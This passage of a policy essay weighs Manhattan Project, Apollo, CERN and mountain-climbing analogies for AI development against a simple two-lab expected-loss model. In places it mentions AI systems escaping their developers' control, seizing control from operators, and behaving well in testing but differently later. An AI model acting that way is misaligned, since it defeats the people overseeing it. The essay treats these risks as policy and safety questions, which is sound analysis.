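Leopold Aschenbrenner made the fullest use of the comparison in June 2024, in *The Project*, another chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He offers it mainly as a prediction. He writes that the American government will have some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, because "no startup can handle superintelligence". He expects Washington to change its mind as abruptly as it did in March 2020, when officials who had dismissed Covid shut down the country within weeks. A few hundred researchers would then move to a secure site, and Congress would spend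 trillions of dollars on chips and power.

Aschenbrenner suggests that the labs might merge more or less voluntarily, or form a joint venture with the government and the cloud companies, on terms like those between the Defense Department and Boeing. He does not expect the government simply to take them over. In late 2026 the leading labs are still separate companies competing for customers, though his timeline allows some time for this to change.

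In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. That wording combines the Manhattan Project with a race, so it assumes that China is also racing to build AGI. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, quote the recommendation but observe that the idea had not yet changed American military or industrial policy much. In February 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2", as Gibbons (2026) notes in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*.

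The White House launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 as an Energy Department programme that uses federal supercomputers and scientific data to speed up research with AI. The historian Adam Tooze (2026), in a column for the Chinese news site Caixin, notes that the administration linked it directly to the Manhattan Project. The two have little in common beyond urgency and the Energy Department's laboratories, some of which date from the bomb project. The mission does not merge the private AI companies' labs, and nobody has defined a single product that would complete it.

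Other writers draw on different features of the project. Hendrycks and colleagues say that several "AI Manhattan Projects" are already under way, meaning large corporate efforts with no state owner. The National Interest's *China Is Winning the AI Race With America's Own Manhattan Project Lessons* (2025) identifies the real lessons as talent and steady research funding. The history supports the lesson about talent, but the project's funding was not steady, since its budget rose more than a hundredfold. People have used the same name to argue for a merger, a science programme and university budgets, so a call for a Manhattan Project does not specify a policy.

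### The case for a national project

Advocates usually begin with the risk of theft. Aschenbrenner thinks that China could easily steal a lab's methods and model weights, and that stolen weights would amount to a copy of superintelligence. He thinks private companies cannot defend themselves against a determined intelligence service, whereas the state could vet researchers, watch them constantly, have them work in secure rooms and guard the data centres. For him, this alone makes a government project necessary. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), the result of a twelve-month inquiry, judges that the Chinese Communist Party has "almost certainly" penetrated every frontier lab, though it concedes that a national project would be hard to set up and secure.

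The original project gives this argument mixed support. Its security kept the bomb from Germany, but Soviet spies were very successful, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. Even with stolen information, the Soviets had to find uranium and build their own factories. The head of their programme said that uranium taken from defeated Germany brought their first reactor forward by about a year. Someone who steals a model's weights has the finished product and needs only enough chips to run it. A leak would therefore do more damage to an AI project than leaks did to the Manhattan Project. This is a good reason for strict security, but it doesn't show that a government could provide it.

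Advocates also want democratic control. Aschenbrenner asks readers to imagine a company's chief executive with final command of the nuclear arsenal. He argues that courts, elections and generals who refuse illegal orders have restrained governments for centuries, while the special governance arrangements of AI labs collapsed at their first test. Gibbons agrees that the nuclear comparison shows the danger of giving one person so much responsibility, but her example is the American president, who can order a nuclear launch alone. Most Americans are uncomfortable with this, members of Congress have tried to limit it, and some other nuclear states require more than one person to agree. Transferring AI from a company to the state does not by itself put more people in charge of it. The Manhattan Project is a particularly bad model for democratic control because it was kept secret from Congress.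 Aschenbrenner acknowledges this in a footnote and suggests that the Senate confirm the key officials.

The safety argument is less familiar and, judging by the figures in the two-lab case, stronger. Aschenbrenner describes officials deciding whether to delay a training run for three months because the safety tests look ambiguous, while intelligence reports suggest that China has stolen the weights. Private labs face commercial pressure to go ahead, and they would have to coordinate before any of them could use its lead for safety work. He is not confident that a government would choose well, but he thinks the alternative comes closer to "praying for the best".

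Suppose Lab A and its rival are in the same country and the government merges them. The same people now decide for both labs, so nobody has to guess r. They repair the system before releasing it, which gives an expected loss of 2 instead of the 10 from releasing the flawed version. Putting competing labs under one owner ends the race between them.

The merger does not do the same for a race with another country, and it may make that race more dangerous. If a war would be as bad as the catastrophe, a merger that raises the risk of war by about eight percentage points or more is no better than releasing the flawed system. Critics of the merger think it could easily raise the risk that much.

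### Sabotage and escalation

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, AI safety researcher Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang agree with Aschenbrenner that superintelligence could give one country control over the others, and they oppose a Manhattan Project for that reason. They picture it as a compound in the American desert that takes chips from private companies. China could see it by satellite and attack it, and a large share of the top researchers would have to be Chinese nationals. They argue that Beijing would have reason to stop the project because its success would leave China at America's mercy, and losing control of the AI would endanger everyone, including China.

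"Superintelligence Strategy" predicts that rivals would start with spying and covert sabotage, such as tampering with training data, and then move to open cyberattacks or even missile strikes on data centres. Burying the data centres would not solve the problem, because construction would take three to five times as long and cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and a rival could sabotage the site before it was finished.

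There are precedents for such attacks. During the Second World War, Norwegian commandos blew up equipment at the plant that supplied heavy water to the German nuclear programme. The Stuxnet computer worm later attacked Iran's uranium centrifuges. But frightened governments do not always strike, and the United States held back after considering whether to cripple China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

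Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to rely on the threat of sabotaging each other's AI projects. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, in which neither side attacks because both would be destroyed. States would keep their data centres away from cities, tell each other which acts would bring which response, and allow inspections. This replaces the Manhattan Project with another nuclear comparison that also fits imperfectly. A nuclear attack is hard to mistake for an accident, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues recommend sabotage partly because training runs often go wrong by themselves, which hides the saboteur. Hidden sabotage can delay a project, but it does not deter a government that blames its own engineers for the failure.

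### An argument against racing from the racers' own assumptions

Katzke and Futerman reason from two assumptions made by advocates of racing to build superintelligence: that it would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this. They do not ask whether superintelligence is near or how likely it is to escape control.

If a government's AI project is about to give it a decisive advantage, its rivals have a reason to attack first. The government will lose its lead if spies can steal the technology, but perfect security may provoke an attack. The advantage can be decisive only if AI improves too fast for others to catch up, which would also leave developers the least time to learn how to control it. The few people in command of a system that could defeat any army could also overpower their own country's institutions, so victory might end the democracy that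 the project was supposed to defend.

They identify three cases in which the danger of war might not arise. First, the rival might not understand what is at stake, but then the United States has no reason to race. Second, the United States might hide its progress, but a project that large would be visible in its energy use, its supply chains and the movements of its researchers. Third, the rival might expect to win, which would give it little reason to attack. This third case may describe the present, since by some estimates the American lead in research is only a few months. But in that case the United States lacks the comfortable lead that is supposed to leave time for safety.

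People who reject the assumption of a decisive advantage can ignore this, but they also lose the main reason for wanting a Manhattan Project, because a country that could catch up gradually would not need an emergency programme.

Katzke and Futerman illustrate how a government might nevertheless persuade itself to build superintelligence. In their example, the government sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, with human survival at stake, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the government holds back. Because it considers Chinese dominance as bad as extinction, it builds its own.

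The example depends heavily on treating those two outcomes as equal. Suppose instead that extinction costs 100, that Chinese dominance costs D, and that China would also have a 10% chance of losing control. The costs are then

building: 10

holding back: 0.2 × (0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × D) = 2 + 0.18D

Holding back is the better choice when D is below about 44. A government that thinks Chinese dominance would be terrible, but less than half as bad as human extinction, should not build. Even a government that considers them equally bad should hold back if an agreement with inspections brings the probability that China builds below 10%.

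Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to wait if the other waits. The payoffs in their table fit this description only if the column player's number comes first, the reverse of the usual order. In the usual order, each country would do better to cooperate whatever the other did, so there would be no dilemma.

### Private companies and an unfinished product

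Tooze objects that references to Los Alamos create urgency and drama but are also too comforting, and so give a cleaned-up picture of the present danger. He argues that AI is new because a technology with such large geopolitical effects grew up in private business, from the logic of search engines and advertising. A Manhattan Project for AI would start with companies that already own the models, employ the experts and sell to the public, whereas in 1942 the government did not have to take nuclear weapons away from anyone.

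Poneman (2024), in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*, thinks governments have already missed the chance to monopolise the technology. He is a former US deputy energy secretary, so he is not hostile to federal laboratories. Gibbons points out that governments keep bombs locked up after developing them, whereas companies release AI models, and much of the harm would come later, from people who use those models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Secrecy before release would not address that harm, although a state owner could decide not to release the models at all.

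*An AI Manhattan Project Is Not Inevitable* suggests that AGI might be less a product like a bomb than an ingredient that thousands of firms combine with their own tools and data. Most military technologies are like this, and governments protect their secrets without owning the industries that supply the ingredients. Aschenbrenner partly concedes this by proposing a joint venture, and he expects private companies to sell civilian applications once the danger has passed. His case then depends on a short period in which one system is decisive. If that period never comes, the state will have merged its most competitive companies unnecessarily.

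### Joseph Rotblat and the missing German bomb

Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project because they thought they were racing Hitler. Byers (2002) writes in *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb* that this fear was fading from 1943, as the war turned in the Allies' favour, and that many of them began to fear for the postwar world instead. Late in 1944 an American intelligence mission, Alsos, reached Strasbourg and found evidence that Germany had no large-scale bomb project, according to The New York Review of Books. German physicists had doubted that they could finish a bomb in time to affect the war, and the Americans had had almost no competition for two years or more.

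Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team, was never happy about working on the bomb and continued only because the Germans might find a shortcut. In March 1944, according to the Nuclear Museum, he heard Groves say over dinner that the bomb's true purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. He stayed, but resigned when he learned in late 1944 that the Germans had given up on building a bomb long before. "I decided that my presence there was no longer justified", he says in *Joseph Rotblat*, a biographical account. The authorities nearly prevented him from leaving and told him not to discuss his reasons with anyone, according to an interview record at Digital Commonwealth.

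Almost everyone else kept working on the bomb. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the project tested a bomb in July. That month about seventy scientists signed a petition, organised by the physicist Leo Szilard, reminding the government that the original aim was defence against the Nazis. In August the United States dropped two bombs on Japan, whose bomb effort had grown to only about a hundred researchers.

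In the terms of the two-lab case, Rotblat had learned that the rival would not release, so stopping would lose nothing. The people who continued were not necessarily irrational. America was still at war with Japan, and some of them were concerned about the Soviet Union, a rival that did build a bomb. But they had changed the reason for the project without deciding whether the new reason justified the same risks and haste. Secrecy contributed to this, because it kept Rotblat from putting his argument to his colleagues.

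A government that started a national AI project because of a Chinese one might find itself in the same position. After two years, it might learn that China was putting its effort into factories and robots and was not trying to build superintelligence. By then the government would have spent enormous sums, thousands of people would depend on the project for their careers, and officials could easily shift their concern to another country. Before the project begins, the government should write down which evidence would end it and who outside the project would see that evidence.

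### The calculation about igniting the atmosphere

In 1942 a small group of physicists met at Berkeley to discuss the bomb. Edward Teller asked whether the heat of an atomic explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse and release enough energy to keep the reaction going, in which case one bomb could burn the whole atmosphere. Oppenheimer was alarmed and told his superior, Arthur Compton. Hans Bethe, later head of the theoretical division at Los Alamos, did the calculation, found the reaction "just incredibly unlikely" and soon convinced the others. Bethe told the story to the science writer John Horgan, who published the interview in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*.

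Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up a fuller calculation in 1946, in a report that the Los Alamos National Laboratory has since released. A fusion fire in the air spreads only if fusion produces energy faster than the hot air loses it as radiation. They found that the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. Because they knew little about the reactions, they deliberately exaggerated the dangers. They assumed, for example, that nitrogen nuclei react about as readily as their size permits, and that the energy stays where the reaction releases it. The margin of safety shrank at very high temperatures, but only bombs far larger than those then planned could have reached those temperatures.

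Even so, the report ends by calling for more work, because the argument was complicated and lacked good experimental support. In 1945, according to the historian Alex Wellerstein's blog Restricted Data, Teller told a colleague that the first test had been riskier than later bombs would be. But Teller was promoting a bigger bomb at the time and had reason to make it look safe by comparison. Time reported that Bethe told a Senate committee soon after the war that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely". He called it impossible only later. A 1979 study ruled it out. Even igniting the oceans would take a 20-million-megaton bomb and twenty times as much deuterium, the heavy form of hydrogen, as they contain.

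The story is popular in discussions of AI because it includes a specific figure for acceptable risk. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, Oppenheimer asked Compton what chance of destroying the world would be acceptable, Compton said three in a million, and the test went ahead because the calculated risk was lower. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to keep the risk from AI near that level.

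The evidence for the number is weak. It comes from a 1959 article in a Sunday newspaper supplement by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Compton. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, by the science writer Philip Ball, gives Buck's figure as three in a million, while Horgan gives it as one in three million, which is nine times stricter. Ball notices that many of Compton's quotations in the article repeat his 1956 memoir almost word for word, and wonders how much of the interview took place. Bethe said that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton, and that Compton had never seen the calculations. The 1946 report gives no probability or threshold. Hendrycks and colleagues also place the scare after Germany's defeat, but by Bethe's account he had settled it three years earlier.

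Buck also quotes Compton as saying it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. If he did say this, he set a limit on L in the middle of a war, the opposite of the attitude people usually borrow from the Manhattan Project.

In the two-lab case, the flawed system's 10% risk is about 33,000 times the threshold that Buck attributed to Compton, and the repaired system's 2% risk is about 6,700 times that threshold. Under any limit close to it, Lab A would not be allowed to release either system, however much it feared its rival, and neither would a national project that inherited both. Readers may well find such a low limit sensible for a danger to everybody, but it needs a separate argument, because the historical record is not enough to show that anybody applied it.

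Years before they had a bomb, the Manhattan Project physicists asked whether it could destroy the world by igniting the atmosphere. They made pessimistic assumptions where they lacked knowledge and got a reassuring answer from physics they understood fairly well. "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities", Bethe wrote. Nobody can yet make a comparable calculation for superintelligence, because no theory predicts what goals a trained system will have the way nuclear physics predicts how fast hot air loses energy. Lab A's 2% estimate would be a judgement by people who might be wrong by a factor of ten, and a government project would have to rely on the same people.

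## The moonshot as a model for AI

Some critics of a Manhattan Project for AI would rather see the United States copy Project Apollo, which landed astronauts on the Moon in 1969. Both programmes spent enormous sums to reach one technical goal quickly. But the Manhattan Project was secret, while President John F. Kennedy announced Apollo's goal and deadline eight years before the landing, and hundreds of millions of people watched the attempt on television.

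Strictly, a moonshot is a project with a public goal, a deadline, a large budget and a result that anyone can see, but companies use the word for almost any bold venture. Alphabet's research laboratory X calls itself "the moonshot factory", and Anthropic's safety roadmap of February 2026 describes some of its security goals as "moonshot R&D projects", according to *What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation*. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) proposes "a thousand moonshots" as the AI equivalent of Kennedy's call, although Kennedy had to choose a single project.

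### How Kennedy chose the Moon

In April 1961 the Soviet Union sent the first human, Yuri Gagarin, into orbit. Two days later, Kennedy asked his advisers whether the United States could catch up anywhere. As Logsdon (1970) recounts in *The Apollo Decision and Its Lessons for Policy-Makers*, Kennedy had no particular attachment to the Moon. His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, remembered him saying he would have preferred a scientific spectacular on Earth, if one had been as dramatic and convincing. On 20 April Kennedy asked Vice President Lyndon Johnson to find a space programme "which promises dramatic results in which we could win".

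The rocket engineer Wernher von Braun told Vice President Lyndon Johnson that a Moon landing would take about ten times the performance of the rockets the Soviets then had, so their head start gave them little advantage. Kennedy could therefore choose a goal distant enough for the United States to overtake them. Nobody has set such a goal for AI, and Scott points out in *Beyond the Space Race* that researchers do not even agree on what AGI means.

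President Eisenhower had refused to approve a Moon landing because his advisers put the cost at $34 to $46 billion and thought the science would not justify it. Apollo cost $25.8 billion between 1960 and 1973, or about $309 billion in 2025 dollars, according to The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* Spending peaked in 1966, three years before the first landing. Dreier (2026) writes in *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo* that the United States funded Apollo "like a race it had to win". The funding stopped after the race was won, and NASA said in its 1973 budget proposal that the programme had met its objectives and needed no more money.

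### Apollo programmes for AI

*Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Chessen and Martell, 2025) makes the fullest case for an Apollo programme for AI. Chessen is a former diplomat, and Martell was the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer. They worry most about public trust. They write that nuclear power has killed only 11 people in the United States in 70 years but spread slowly because people associate it with nuclear weapons. They expect a secret military AGI project to make people suspicious of AI in the same way.

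Their programme would teach people to use AI, help small businesses adopt it, and build applications for schools, hospitals and cyber defence. It would also fund safety and security research, technical approaches that companies neglect, a national data store, new power stations and careful diplomacy with China. They say Apollo took about 0.4% of GDP a year, which would be $100 billion today. That fits the peak years, but Apollo averaged about 0.2% over the whole period.

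Most of this has little to do with Apollo. Chessen and Martell set no deadline, and their four goals for AGI are that it be trustworthy, reflect American values, benefit Americans broadly and strengthen national security. None of these is an event the public could watch on television. Chessen and Martell borrow Apollo's openness and budget but not its single target, although Logsdon considered concentration of effort and control the essence of the approach. The advice offices they suggest for small businesses are modeled on government extension offices, which help farmers take up new methods.

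Others want a crash programme for safety alone. *A+AI* (2024) discusses one under international control, perhaps run through the network of AI safety institutes that several governments have set up. It starts from an earlier call for companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethics. If there is now one safety researcher for every 30 other AI researchers, meeting that target would take at least 15 times as many safety researchers. But *A+AI* also estimates that there are only about 500 safety researchers and 50,000 to 100,000 other AI researchers, in which case it would take 50 to 100 times as many.

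Europe's counterpart to the moonshot is a "CERN for AI". Twelve states founded CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, in 1954 to share machines that none of them wanted to pay for alone. It publishes its results and has no deadline and no opponent. In July 2024 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, proposed a European AI Research Council that would pool resources as CERN does. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, welcomes the plan in *Why EU's AI development needs a CERN moment* as a way to catch up with the United States and China. In *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, it estimates that a centre able to compete with the leading companies by 2026 would need about 200,000 of Nvidia's advanced chips.

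That is much more like a company than a physics laboratory. The think tank lists security among its main requirements, and a laboratory that must protect its best models from theft cannot publish everything the way CERN does. The Commission's own plan became a Resource for AI Science in Europe, which EMBL's *A European strategy for AI in science* (2025) treats as a foundation. Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens were less satisfied. CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that they insisted on a single research centre and warned against diluting or repackaging the idea.

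Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has the original CERN more in mind. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big AI companies in the world would join it. He answered "I think so" and added that he had always dreamed of scientific collaboration as AGI came close, according to New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026). The interviewer assumed the hardest part, which is getting rivals to agree. In the two-lab case, this sets r, the probability that the rival also waits, to 1, which makes waiting better whatever the value of L, the harm from losing the lead.

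Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who supports a CERN for AI, concedes in *My recent lecture at Berkeley* that the biggest obstacle is that nobody has a detailed plan that fits the incentives of companies and governments. *A CERN for AI is a distraction* objects more harshly, arguing that AI safety lacks enforcement and political will more than it lacks research. It proposes a treaty with red lines, followed by an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons.

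### The moon and the ghetto

Whether more research would help depends on the problem. In *The Moon and the Ghetto* (1977), the economist Richard Nelson asked why a country that could put a man on the Moon could not solve the problems of its poorest neighbourhoods. As Issues in Science and Technology's *Can a Moonshot Fix Poverty After All?* sums it up, the Moon was easier because people largely agreed on the goal, had a decent idea of how to reach it and could easily see what worked. Shortly before the first landing, the civil rights leader Ralph Abernathy led poor families to the launch site to protest at the expense. NASA's head, Thomas Paine, told them that poverty made Apollo "look like child's play", according to Smithsonian Magazine's *While NASA Was Landing on the Moon*.

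Logsdon reached a similar view by studying the decision to go to the Moon. In 1961 a landing needed no technological breakthrough, only bigger versions of things that engineers already understood, and three years of debate since the first satellite had shown who would support it. He thought that another "Apollo-like" decision would need a goal known to be feasible, a debate that had already shown who would support it, a crisis, and leaders able to use that crisis. He added that the Apollo approach would fail wherever success depended on changing deep-seated behaviour.

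Nelson later developed a more precise test with Daniel Sarewitz, a scholar of science policy, by comparing vaccines with the teaching of reading. ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* describes their three rules. First, the technology itself must contain most of what connects the problem to its solution, as a vaccine does, so that it works even in a badly run health system. Second, people must be able to judge the results without much dispute. Third, research should improve a method that already works. Medicine has had such a method for vaccination for two centuries, but schools have never had one for teaching reading.

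Keeping thieves from copying a model's weights fits these rules fairly well. Everyone who wants it done agrees on what success would be, a lab can hire people to attempt the theft, and computer security is an established field. But thieves adapt, so a security programme that stopped once it had met its objectives, as Apollo did, would soon be out of date. Another good candidate is equipment that would let outsiders check a lab's safety claims without learning its secrets. Brundage counts this among the unsolved problems of arms control. Such equipment would also be politically useful, because a lab that can check on its rival has better grounds for raising r.

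Making a superintelligence do what people want is poorly suited to a moonshot. *A+AI* quotes Kaushik and Korda, who object to a crash programme because ten thousand researchers have "ten thousand different ideas" of what AI safety means and how to achieve it. Their objection combines disagreement about the goal with disagreement about the method. Not knowing how to reach a goal is a reason to fund several methods at once, as the Manhattan Project did with uranium. Disagreement about the goal is a worse problem, but hardly anybody disputes that an AI system should not seize control from the people who run it. This part of safety lacks a working method to improve. It also lacks a test that would settle whether a new method had succeeded, because a system that behaves well during testing may behave differently later. Sarewitz and Nelson would still fund such research, but they would describe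 it honestly as basic science that may take a long time and may fail.

Some questions that people treat as part of AI safety, such as how much risk the public should bear and who should decide, are more like the problem of urban poverty than the Moon landing, because research can't settle them.

Even a successful invention has to reach the people who need it, as Mowery, Nelson and Martin argue about climate change in *Technology policy and global warming*. The government designed Apollo, paid for it and was its only customer, whereas clean energy needs millions of buyers around the world who already own something cheaper. AI safety techniques also depend on others adopting them. If a technique makes a model slower or more expensive, a lab that fears its rivals has a reason not to use it, however well it works. Mowery and colleagues point instead to programmes such as American agricultural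 research, in which state and federal governments share the cost and local research stations adapt the results to their own soils and crops.

### Deadlines and the Apollo 1 fire

On 27 January 1967, Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee were rehearsing a launch in an Apollo spacecraft when a fire broke out. NASA had filled the cabin with pure oxygen at slightly above normal air pressure, in which nylon and Velcro burn fiercely. The hatch opened inwards, so the pressure of the hot gas held it shut, and all three men died. NASA had not classed the rehearsal as dangerous, because the rocket held no fuel. Its earlier spacecraft had also used pure oxygen, and none had caught fire.

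The flight director Gene Kranz recalled telling his team afterwards that they had been too "gung ho" about the schedule. NASA flew no astronauts for the next twenty months. Engineers designed a hatch that opened outwards in seconds, replaced much of the flammable material and mixed nitrogen into the cabin air for launch.

Apollo still met its deadline, with five months to spare, because Kennedy had allowed extra time. NASA had told Johnson in April 1961 that a landing might be possible in 1967, but Kennedy promised only that it would happen before the decade was out. If he had promised 1967, NASA would have had to either miss the deadline or fly a spacecraft it knew was a fire hazard.

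A deadline can make a lab hurry even without pressure from a rival. Suppose Lab A has promised the public a release within three months, and missing the date would be a loss of 9 on the scale where a catastrophe is a loss of 100. Suppose also that its rival is certain to wait. Waiting six months for the repair now means a loss of 2 + 9 = 11, and releasing the flawed system means a loss of 10, so Lab A releases it. If it had promised a release within the year, waiting would mean a loss of only 2, and it would wait.

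*What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation* presents Apollo as a model of rigorous safety under extreme competitive pressure, and credits NASA's step-by-step testing. This is partly right, since crews practised in Earth orbit and then in lunar orbit before anyone landed. But NASA also took gambles that succeeded. It flew all three stages of the Saturn V rocket together on the first test to save time, instead of testing them one by one, and it sent a crew around the Moon on the rocket's third flight.

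The Moon missions also risked the lives of volunteers. Neil Armstrong, the first man on the Moon, said many years later that he had given his crew a 90% chance of getting home. That leaves the same 10% chance of disaster as Lab A's flawed system, and many people admire him for accepting it. A lab that calls its product a moonshot invites some of the same admiration for imposing a risk on people who never agreed to it.

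### A race and a treaty

Chessen and Martell hope that presenting AGI as a peaceful scientific project would make conflict with China less likely. Apollo is an odd example, since Kennedy wanted it to beat the Soviets, and Chessen and Martell also write of strengthening American dominance in AI. A Chinese official could reasonably take the talk of dominance more seriously than the talk of peaceful science.

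But the space race left room for cooperation. In June 1961, ten days after announcing the goal of a Moon landing, Kennedy suggested to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that their countries go together, and Khrushchev declined. Kennedy proposed a joint expedition publicly at the United Nations on 20 September 1963, asking why the first flight to the Moon should be "a matter of national competition". He was killed two months later, and Congress barred NASA from spending money on a joint landing without its consent. Neither side had a lead to protect by the time American and Soviet crews first met in orbit in 1975, six years after the first Moon landing.

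The rivals had more success agreeing on rules. The Outer Space Treaty, which both countries signed on the day of the Apollo 1 fire, forbids states to put nuclear weapons in orbit or claim the Moon as territory. It did not require either country to slow down. Either could still lose the race, so both had a reason to limit what the winner could do.

In the two-lab case, such a treaty would leave r alone and lower L. With r at 0.4 and L at 8, the expected loss from waiting is 11.6, and Lab A should release its flawed system. If an agreement on what the leader may do with its lead cut L to 2, the expected loss from waiting would fall to 8, and Lab A should wait, even though it trusts its rival no more than before. Such an agreement may be easier to negotiate than a pause, but it depends on the loser being able to enforce it. The Soviet Union lost the race to the Moon but kept its missiles, so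 the United States could not have broken the treaty without consequences. If superintelligence gave its first owner a decisive military advantage, nobody could enforce the agreement.

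## AI development as a mountain climb

When people compare AI development to a mountain climb, height corresponds to capability, the summit to something like superintelligence, and a fall to an accident or a loss of control. A fall from higher up does more damage. Climbers often rope themselves together, so one person's slip endangers everyone on the rope. Mountaineers regularly turn back, and often try again the next year, whereas a runner who stops loses the race and a moonshot that misses its deadline has failed.

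In the two-lab case, the climbing metaphor makes waiting an ordinary choice for Lab A. It sets L, the loss from giving up the lead, to zero, because the mountain will still be there in six months. The expected loss from waiting is then 10 − 8r, where r is the chance that the rival also waits. This is below 10 whenever r is above zero. If r is only 0.1, Lab A expects to lose 9.2 by waiting and 10 by releasing. Someone who pictures both labs on one rope will put r close to 1, since a climber can't go on while the person tied to them stands still.

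Climbers have sometimes cared a great deal about being first. In July 1865, Edward Whymper's party made the first ascent of the Matterhorn while Jean-Antoine Carrel's party was still climbing the Italian side. Carrel saw them at the top and turned back. On the way down, the least experienced member of Whymper's seven-man party slipped, and four of the men fell to their deaths. The other three survived because the rope broke. Carrel reached the summit three days later but is much less famous. Superintelligence would be a first ascent too, so an adviser who thinks of AI as a climb still has to find out what would be lost by coming second.

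### Who uses the metaphor

The climb metaphor is much rarer than the race metaphor. It appears mainly in interviews, essays and one philosophy paper, whereas the White House put the word "race" in the title of its AI plan.

The best-known version uses a car instead of climbers. In September 2024, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, told a Montreal conference that developing AI was like driving a winding mountain road in fog (Lowey, 2024, *AI development is like speeding in a car*). In *A Potential Path to Safer AI Development*, Bengio (2025) puts the reader's loved ones in the car, on a new road with no signposts or guardrails. He adds an "incredible prize at the top" in *Introducing LawZero*, the post that launched his non-profit safety organisation, where he also writes that competition between companies and countries pushes them to accelerate without enough caution.

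The danger on Bengio's road comes more from speed and poor visibility than from height, so the remedy is to slow down and see better. He calls his research project, Scientist AI, the "headlights and guardrails". The system would explain and predict but have no goals of its own, and it would block another AI's action if the risk of harm were too high.

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, used a mountain to explain why he had founded a new company, Safe Superintelligence. In Reuters' *Ilya Sutskever on how AI will change and his new startup* (2024), he says his team has identified a different mountain from the one he worked on before. He expects everything we know about AI to change at the top, and says "the most important superintelligence safety work will take place" then. The metaphor can make this plan seem reckless, because a mountaineer should not wait until the summit to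 work out the descent, but Sutskever may be right that nobody can study some safety problems until the system exists. He said the company's first product would be safe superintelligence.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind closed the keynote at Google's annual conference in May 2026 by saying "We're at the foothills of the singularity", his term for the era that very powerful AI is opening. Albergotti (2026) reports in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’* that Hassabis chose the words deliberately. Foothills suggest a long climb ahead and little danger of falling at this stage.

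Bengio and Hassabis both still use the race metaphor. Bengio said "we're racing ahead" in the same 2024 talk, and CBS News quoted him using the metaphor again in the headline *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*. At Stanford in June 2026, Hassabis spoke of the foothills and also worried about a "race to the bottom" among the top labs (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026). They seem to need the mountain metaphor to describe the uncertainty and the race metaphor to explain why nobody slows down.

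In *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) says that a developer must keep the most powerful system it has built within the range it can handle safely. He mentions Everest only as a joke, comparing this to advising a climber to keep going up and not fall. His "waystations" are the closest thing in these debates to camps on a mountain. They are intermediate goals, such as a global pause or AI systems that can help with safety research, that should make the rest of the way easier. Companies that set safety thresholds mostly use terms that don't come from climbing, such as red lines, tripwires and critical capability levels.

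### An argument against safety measures

In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* (2024), the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Josh Dever and John Hawthorne use climbing to argue that some safety measures may make AI more dangerous. They ask the reader to imagine watching a climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to help her get higher. Giving it to her would be irresponsible, because she would still fall, and a fall from higher up could kill her instead of breaking a few bones.

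They think AI safety has the same structure:

1. AI will at some point have a safety failure, which they define as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we expect the result to be.
3. We expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we take safety measures than if we don't.
4. We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse.

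It follows that we shouldn't take the safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues offer this as a puzzle and challenge anyone who finds the conclusion repugnant to say which premise is false. They exempt most ordinary safety work. Sterilising surgical instruments, for example, doesn't make them more dangerous over time.

They consider three kinds of reply. Optimists deny that failure is certain, because safety might improve faster than danger grows. Mitigators accept that AI will fail but hope to limit the damage, as a net under the climber would. Holists think it a mistake to look only at the first failure. In one example, a terrorist plans to blow up a village, then a town, then a city, and you can save only the village. Saving it makes the first successful attack larger, but you should obviously save it anyway.

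Against the optimists, Cappelen and colleagues mainly argue that every safeguard depends on fallible people and devices, which limits its reliability. They add that near-perfect safety requires precision, like hitting an ever smaller bullseye, whereas almost any random use of great power does harm. They use the same points against mitigation, since undoing damage is usually harder than preventing it. The terrorist example, they say, works only because the later attacks will happen whatever you do, and nobody can be that sure of an AI Armageddon. This answer is awkward for them because their own first premise also claims certainty, though about a smaller disaster.

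### Whether a fall is certain

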